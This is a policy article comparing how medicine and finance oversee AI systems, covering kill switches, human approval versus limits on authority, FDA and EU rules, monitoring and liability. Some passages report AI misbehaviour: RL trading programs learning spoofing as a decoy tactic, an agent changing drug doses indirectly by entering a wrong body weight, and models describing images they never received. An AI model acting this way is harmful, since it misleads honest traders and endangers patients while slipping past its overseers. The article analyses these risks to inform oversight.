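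A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for everyone. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check the news and find buyers, and interrupts selling that triggers more selling, including sales caused by herding. A circuit breaker wouldn't have helped Knight, because the faulty trades pushed some shares up and others down without causing a large fall in the index.

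Breeden said in the June 2026 speech that officials were considering whether markets need similar guardrails against faulty AI models, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. One difficulty is deciding what should trigger them. A large fall in prices is easy to measure, but an exchange can't easily tell whether AI caused it or investors are responding sensibly to bad news.

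### When stopping does harm

Shutting down an AI system can disrupt a vital service. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record this objection from a group that includes banks and technology companies. Some members gave the example of a kill switch that stops one system but also delays payments across the financial system. A fault in an unrelated program could then make wages arrive late.

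Halts can also change how investors behave beforehand. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Investors may have hurried to sell before a halt could stop them from trading.

The objection applies most strongly to a single switch that turns off everything. A bank could instead stop an AI agent from starting new payments while ordinary software completes those that customers have already authorised. A trading firm could block a program from taking on new risk but still let it make trades that reduce its positions.

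If a program that adjusts a ventilator fails, switching off the ventilator could kill the patient, so the ventilator should return to a fixed setting and alert a nurse. If a program that only gives advice fails, doctors usually work without it. That fallback is weaker if doctors have lost practice, or if the hospital has cut staff because the program saved time.

### Approving each action or limiting authority

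*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from a person *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A person *over* the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall results. Firms can combine supervision *on* and *over* the loop with strict limits on what the system may do.

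Breeden thinks relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". Knight's 4 million trades illustrate the problem in fast markets, but many medical decisions leave enough time for a person to consider them properly. Approval makes most sense when an action is rare, serious and hard to reverse. The examples below show where each arrangement might suit medicine and trading.

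| Arrangement | Medicine | Trading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Starting chemotherapy | Launching a new strategy or making an unusually large trade | Approval can become routine |
| A person monitors and steps in | Adjusting insulin on a hospital ward | Splitting a client's order over a day | The person may notice too late |
| Limits on authority, with later review | Renewing existing prescriptions within set doses | Making markets with caps on positions and losses | Harm can build up within the limits |

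Limits can also make approval more meaningful. Suppose a pharmacist has eight hours to approve 960 prescriptions, or 30 seconds for each. If fixed rules let the 90% that are routine renewals go through automatically, the pharmacist has five minutes for each of the remaining 96. The 864 automatic renewals still need some supervision, which the pharmacist's colleagues could provide by checking a random sample and looking for patterns, such as one drug causing an unusual number of hospital admissions.

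Good limits are harder to write for an agent that works across several systems than for a program that can only buy and sell shares. A hospital might forbid an agent to change drug doses but allow it to correct patients' records. If the pharmacy's software calculates doses from body weight, the agent could change a dose by entering the wrong weight, without breaking the rule or asking anyone to approve a prescription.

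## Do the rules of medicine and finance fit systems that learn and act?

Hospitals and trading firms set many of these limits themselves, but the law sets others, and it works differently in the two sectors. Medical regulators mostly examine a product before anyone may sell it, then leave doctors to decide how to use it. Financial regulators make the firm that runs a trading program responsible for testing it, limiting its orders and monitoring it, but don't approve the program themselves.

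| | Medical software in the US | Trading programs in the US and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | The maker usually shows that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale | The firm tests the program itself |
| Changes | A significant change needs new authorisation, unless the FDA has agreed to it in advance | The firm tests and approves its own changes |
| Monitoring | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Firms watch orders as they trade, and exchanges and regulators look for manipulation |
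| Liability | Doctor, hospital and maker may each be liable, and they disagree about the split | Mainly the firm, and sometimes a named manager |

### Which medical programs the FDA reviews

The FDA can review a program only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
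- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about care.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on how it applies these conditions, making it more lenient than the 2022 version. For example, a program may now offer a doctor a single recommendation without FDA review if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

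Under these conditions, a vision model that reads X-rays is always a device, while a language model that applies published guidelines to a patient's notes may be exempt. An RL program like the AI Clinician would probably need authorisation, because a doctor can see that it rates one dose above another but can't see a medical reason for the rating.

This exemption covers only software that advises professionals, not patients. But whether a program is a device also depends on what its maker intends it for. A company that offers a chatbot for general use, and doesn't market it for diagnosis, may stay outside the FDA's rules even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Such questions are the most common use of language models in medicine, and this use is among the least regulated.

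### Grading risk on two axes

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text. The paper has no legal force. It doesn't propose any change in policy or address whether the agency would need new legal powers, according to its accompanying FDA page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that an FDA official has since said the goal is formal guidance. That could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

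The discussion paper grades each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, lists some of the FDA's examples:

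| What the software does | Lower consequences if wrong | Higher consequences if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't lower its grade. It would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end by telling someone what to do. For software that decides who needs urgent care, the FDA would count both missed emergencies and needless trips to hospital, because a program that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies but still be unsafe.

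The grid accounts for how severe an error would be and, through the level of supervision, whether someone might catch it, but it leaves out scale and correlation. A program that advises one clinic would get the same grade as one that advises 500 hospitals, although a fault in the second could harm far more people at once. Covington also points out that the paper doesn't explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing classes of device.

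The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes in its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that small differences in grading could lead to large differences in regulation, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries.

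It also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it, since a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment is safer than one that changes a drug dose. That example is fair, but the evidence supports the FDA's general concern. In the Oxford study, participants were barely better than chance at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions.

### Testing software as if it were a doctor

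More than 96% of AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, according to an American Hospital Association figure in 24x7, a trade magazine. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. This works reasonably well for a program that measures a tumour in the same way as an older one, but less well for a model that can answer almost any question, because no older product does the same thing and nobody can test every question.

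The FDA is therefore considering a test of competence modelled on the licensing of doctors. Examiners test a new doctor's knowledge and reasoning on a sample of the cases the doctor might meet, and supervisors then observe the doctor with patients. For software, the first stage would be benchmarks covering ten areas, including recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. Agents would also have to show that they can detect a failed tool and stop for human approval before an irreversible step.

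The second stage, clinical confirmation, would use one or more of five methods, depending on the risk:

1. The maker runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs in a working clinic, but staff don't see its output.
3. Actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

This two-stage design addresses some of the problems with exam scores. In the Oxford study, a model's exam scores were a poor predictor of how well people did when they used it. Tests with actors playing patients would probably have revealed much of that difference. The first two methods would not have revealed it, because nobody relies on the device in either.

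However, a test on a sample of tasks is weaker evidence of a model's abilities than of a doctor's. A licensing exam can be short because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can work out a difficult diagnosis can almost certainly also tell whether an X-ray is attached to a message. AI models, by contrast, have described images they never received, and GPT-6 Astra could locate structures in a 3D scan well but did badly at microscopy. The Chamber similarly objects that the word "competency" suggests a general, humanlike ability, and it wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device is for.

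The FDA also has to choose a standard for judging the software. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. A program that only matched the median clinician could help patients who would otherwise see a weaker doctor, or no doctor, but harm those who would have seen a better one. A panel is a stricter standard, and more appropriate for a program meant to replace a specialist.

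Some products are being developed under the existing rules. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale, to at least two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. Sources disagree about whether any device that uses generative AI is on sale. MedTech Dive reports that none uses the technology in a regulated way, while Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a generative AI device.

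### Europe's delayed duties for medical AI

In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from an independent testing organisation under the existing medical device law. The EU AI Act adds duties for these products, including risk management, checks on training data, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. It also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias.

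These extra duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. Makers therefore can't be sure which duties will apply or when. In the meantime, the device law still applies to medical AI.

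### Trading firms test their own programs

No US or EU authority has to approve a trading program before a firm uses it. In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their size or price. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for breaking this rule.

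The EU's rules on testing are more detailed. A firm must test a trading program before using it or substantially changing it, in an environment separate from the live market. The tests must show that the program behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working under stress. The firm must then limit the program's first live use, for example by capping the number of securities it trades and the value of its orders. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the past six months.

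Order limits suit learned behaviour well because they work the same way however a program chooses its orders. The ban on unintended behaviour is harder to apply. A tester can compare a fixed-rule program's behaviour with a specification, because the designer intended each rule, but the designer of an RL program specifies a reward and leaves the program to find the behaviour. If an RL program learns to trade less aggressively against its rivals, the designer may not have intended that, but no test result would contradict the design.

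The simulator is another weak point, since a firm can pass its own tests in a simulated market that reacts unrealistically to its orders. The EU AI Act doesn't address this problem, because its list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading.

### When a system changes after testing

A medical device maker in the US can get some changes to a device approved in advance. It submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. For example, a company might plan to retrain a mammography program on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers in a fixed set of test scans. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale.

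These plans suit changes that the maker controls, but many new medical products run on a general model that another company owns and updates. The FDA is asking how device makers should detect such updates and check their effects, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device maker could use a contract to keep its product on one version of the model, or rerun its benchmarks every night to detect unannounced changes.

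The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their training data and known medical failures, and promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The agency recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A large developer may earn little from medical devices relative to its other business, so the models that device makers most want to use might have no file. Device makers could put some pressure on developers by choosing suppliers that cooperate.

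Under EU trading rules, a person designated by senior management must authorise each substantial update to a firm's trading software, and the firm remains fully responsible for software it buys from others. A program that keeps learning while it trades doesn't fit these rules easily, because it changes slightly after every order and there is no obvious moment for approval. A firm can avoid the problem by freezing the live program, training a copy separately, and testing the copy before it replaces the original, so that each replacement is an ordinary update. The firm then adapts somewhat more slowly to the market, but it always knows which version it tested.

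### Watching for harm after release

The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. To monitor a product, makers could rerun the original benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real output, and look for gradual declines in accuracy. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring covers later versions and patients and can be funded from sales. Innolitics sells services of this kind, but its point about versions is sound because developers replace models faster than researchers can finish trials.

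But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and it can be slow to detect small increases in errors. If an update raised a program's rate of serious errors from 2% to 3%, clinicians would have to review about 1,700 outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 200 reviews a month, that would take almost nine months, and the developer might have replaced the model again by then. A jump to 20% would be obvious in the first month's sample.

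Reviewing outputs also can't reveal harm that looks like ordinary illness, such as a few extra deaths from slightly wrong sepsis doses. The exchange is therefore more reasonable for a program whose mistakes people can recognise and correct, such as one that drafts reports, than for one that chooses treatments.

The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Device makers resist a general duty to monitor. AdvaMed, their main trade group, wants the FDA to rely on existing quality rules and warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm safety and innovation, Healthcare Dive reports. The American Hospital Association, responding in December 2025 to an earlier FDA consultation, suggested makers could submit detailed monitoring plans to simplify authorisation. Hospitals would benefit because many lack the staff to test every product themselves.

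At an FDA meeting in November 2024, patient advocate Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI was used in decisions or messages about their care, according to MedTech Dive. Cordovano also asked for a way for patients to give structured feedback. Telling patients when AI is used would help with monitoring as well as consent, since they can't report a suspected AI error if they don't know AI was involved. The consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA at the time to adopt stricter requirements.

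Trading already has much closer monitoring than medicine. EU rules require a firm's systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem such as a breached limit. In their reports to regulators, firms must also identify the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the trade. Regulators can then trace a suspicious pattern across the market to particular programs. US hospitals generally don't have to keep a similar record of which version of a model was used to advise on which patient. Without that record, pooled data from hundreds of hospitals wouldn't show which version caused extra deaths.

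The labels identify only a firm's own algorithm, so two funds that rent the same language model would report different codes. A regulator could see both funds selling at once without learning that they had the same supplier.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

A patient injured by bad AI advice might sue the doctor who followed it, the hospital that installed the system or the company that made it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own products. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a similar position. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association wants the vendor, manufacturer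 or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. The AMA also wants laws that protect doctors who choose not to use AI or don't follow its recommendation.

Doctors have a good reason to want that protection, because if AI advice becomes a normal part of care, patients could sue them for ignoring correct advice as well as for following wrong advice. But full protection would remove one incentive to take good advice seriously, and clinicians in the Penda trial already did not act on much of the AI tool's good advice. The AMA represents doctors and AdvaMed represents makers, and each group's proposals would shift costs towards someone else.

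The AMA's own framework for medical agents, published in October, is more balanced. Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it divides accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Suppose a mammography program works as advertised, but a hospital cuts costs by removing the radiologist who was meant to check its results. Under this principle, the hospital would bear most of the responsibility for a missed cancer. If the maker had released a faulty update without telling anyone, the maker would bear most of it. The framework isn't binding, but courts and people drafting contracts could use the same reasoning.

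California's incoming laws make hospitals and clinics, not only developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026). A hospital can't inspect a model's training, but it chooses the product, the staffing and the patients. Being responsible for those choices gives the hospital a reason to test the product locally.

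FDA authorisation protects some device makers from lawsuits, though probably few makers of AI devices. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that passed the FDA's most demanding review. An earlier ruling left makers open to such claims if their devices came through the 510(k) pathway, as nearly all AI devices have. If the FDA created a new, more thorough process for generative AI, Congress or the courts would have to decide whether it carried the same protection.

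The EU is making it easier to sue software makers. A new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it as long as the claim is at least likely to be true. Makers can also be liable for defects they introduce in later updates. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it will help a patient harmed because a program missed their cancer, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as money an investor loses through a trading agent.

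### Who answers for a trading agent?

Trading rules usually identify someone to hold responsible. A broker is responsible for the orders it sends to the exchange, whatever produced them. In the US, the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm must register and pass an exam. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes a named executive responsible for each important part of a firm, and regulators can penalise an executive who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

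This works best when one firm builds, owns and runs the program. But an agent might use one company's model and another's trading tools, and act for a customer who wrote only a general instruction. US law requires many people who give paid advice on futures trading to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). If a general-purpose agent gave the advice, it is unclear who would have to register, since the developer may not know that anyone uses the model for futures and the customer is only advising themselves. In October 2026, the CFTC's chair raised questions about registration and liability.

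In 2015 the CFTC proposed to register more automated traders, but in 2020 it abandoned the plan and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. Registering every agent would probably achieve little, because anyone can create thousands of them in a day. A more practical rule would hold the broker or exchange member that connects an agent to the market responsible for the agent's orders, as existing rules mostly do. That would protect the market from faulty orders, but it wouldn't settle who compensates a customer for bad advice.

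### Manipulation that nobody intended

Under US law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it, so prosecutors have to show intent. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first US criminal trial for spoofing. The programmer who wrote Coscia's software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act "like a decoy".

Simulations have shown that an RL program rewarded only for profit can learn the same tactic. Nobody would have asked for a decoy, and its table of values or neural network would contain no statement of purpose. A language model might leave a written explanation, but in experiments traders' messages have been a poor guide to their behaviour. A prosecutor would have trouble proving intent, although the honest traders on the other side would lose just as much as if the tactic were deliberate.

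The problem is smaller once people know what the program is doing. A manager who sees repeated spoofing alerts and leaves the program running has chosen to let it continue, and some US manipulation rules cover recklessness as well as intent. Regulators can also penalise a firm for poor supervision without proving that it meant to manipulate prices. Without a duty to supervise, a firm would have a reason not to look closely at what its program had learned.

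The EU's Market Abuse Regulation fits learned behaviour better because an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, whether or not anyone intended that. A trader can defend the order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. But regulators need good data to tell misleading cancellations from the ordinary cancellations of honest market makers. Criminal cases in the EU still generally require intent.

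Neither approach would easily cover programs that learn to compete less. US antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and there is none when programs learn separately to trade cautiously. Trading too little also sends no false signal. Legislators could extend the law to cover the effect on prices, but a court would then have to decide how aggressively a firm should have traded, and many firms trade cautiously for good reasons.

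### Are new rules necessary?

British financial regulators mostly rely on technology-neutral rules, which require the same result whatever tools a firm uses. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for stress tests based on AI failures and for practical guidance from the FCA by the end of the year. It also wanted the government to start using its powers to put important technology suppliers under direct supervision. The Bank of England rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach in its April reply.

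*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), an independent review for the FCA, then found that the regulatory framework "remains sound" and that firms wanted clarity on how to apply it. No firm argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime. Firms rarely ask for stricter liability, so this is weak evidence that the regime is adequate, but it does suggest that they can work with it. The FCA published guidance on agents in November. The review covered services for ordinary customers, so it supports fewer conclusions about trading desks.

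The strongest argument for technology-neutral rules is that they don't go out of date as quickly. Mills counted more than 20 leading models released during a review that lasted less than a year, so a rule written around one kind of model could be obsolete before it took effect. It can also be hard to define the technology a rule covers. In 2023 the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. Critics objected that the definition could cover even simple tools such as spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. Knight Capital also broke an existing rule in its failure, so better compliance would have helped more than another rule.

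A technology-neutral rule helps only if it applies to the company concerned. About 26% of people in the FCA's consumer research trusted general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few of them realised that they wouldn't have the usual routes to compensation if the advice was wrong. General chatbots similarly fall outside the FDA's device rules. In both sectors, a company that offers a specialised product can face strict duties, while one that offers a general model giving similar advice faces few. Mills recommends that the FCA "secure and adapt" the boundary of what it regulates.

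Rules for individual firms also can't deal with failures that no single firm can see. A hundred firms could each test their agents properly and still all sell at once because they share a model. Mills calls for supervision of the whole system, including shared models and suppliers, with AI tools to help the FCA find patterns across firms. The FCA would need to know which firms use which models, and existing reports don't include that information.

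American opinion on medical AI is similarly divided. AdvaMed has argued that the FDA already has enough power over generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Mondaq's legal analysis, *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, concludes that the proposed competence test would "almost certainly" require Congress to change the law. The FDA could still do a good deal without a new law, such as asking for repeated and reworded tests in applications it already reviews.

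Most of the gaps are specific enough to fix without a separate legal code for AI. Lawmakers could require hospitals and trading firms to record which model and version they used, require model suppliers to tell customers in these sectors about updates, and judge market manipulation in civil cases by its effects. General chatbots are harder to regulate because, if every answer about health or money were treated as professional advice, companies might block useful answers along with dangerous ones. That would most hurt people who can't easily see a doctor or adviser.
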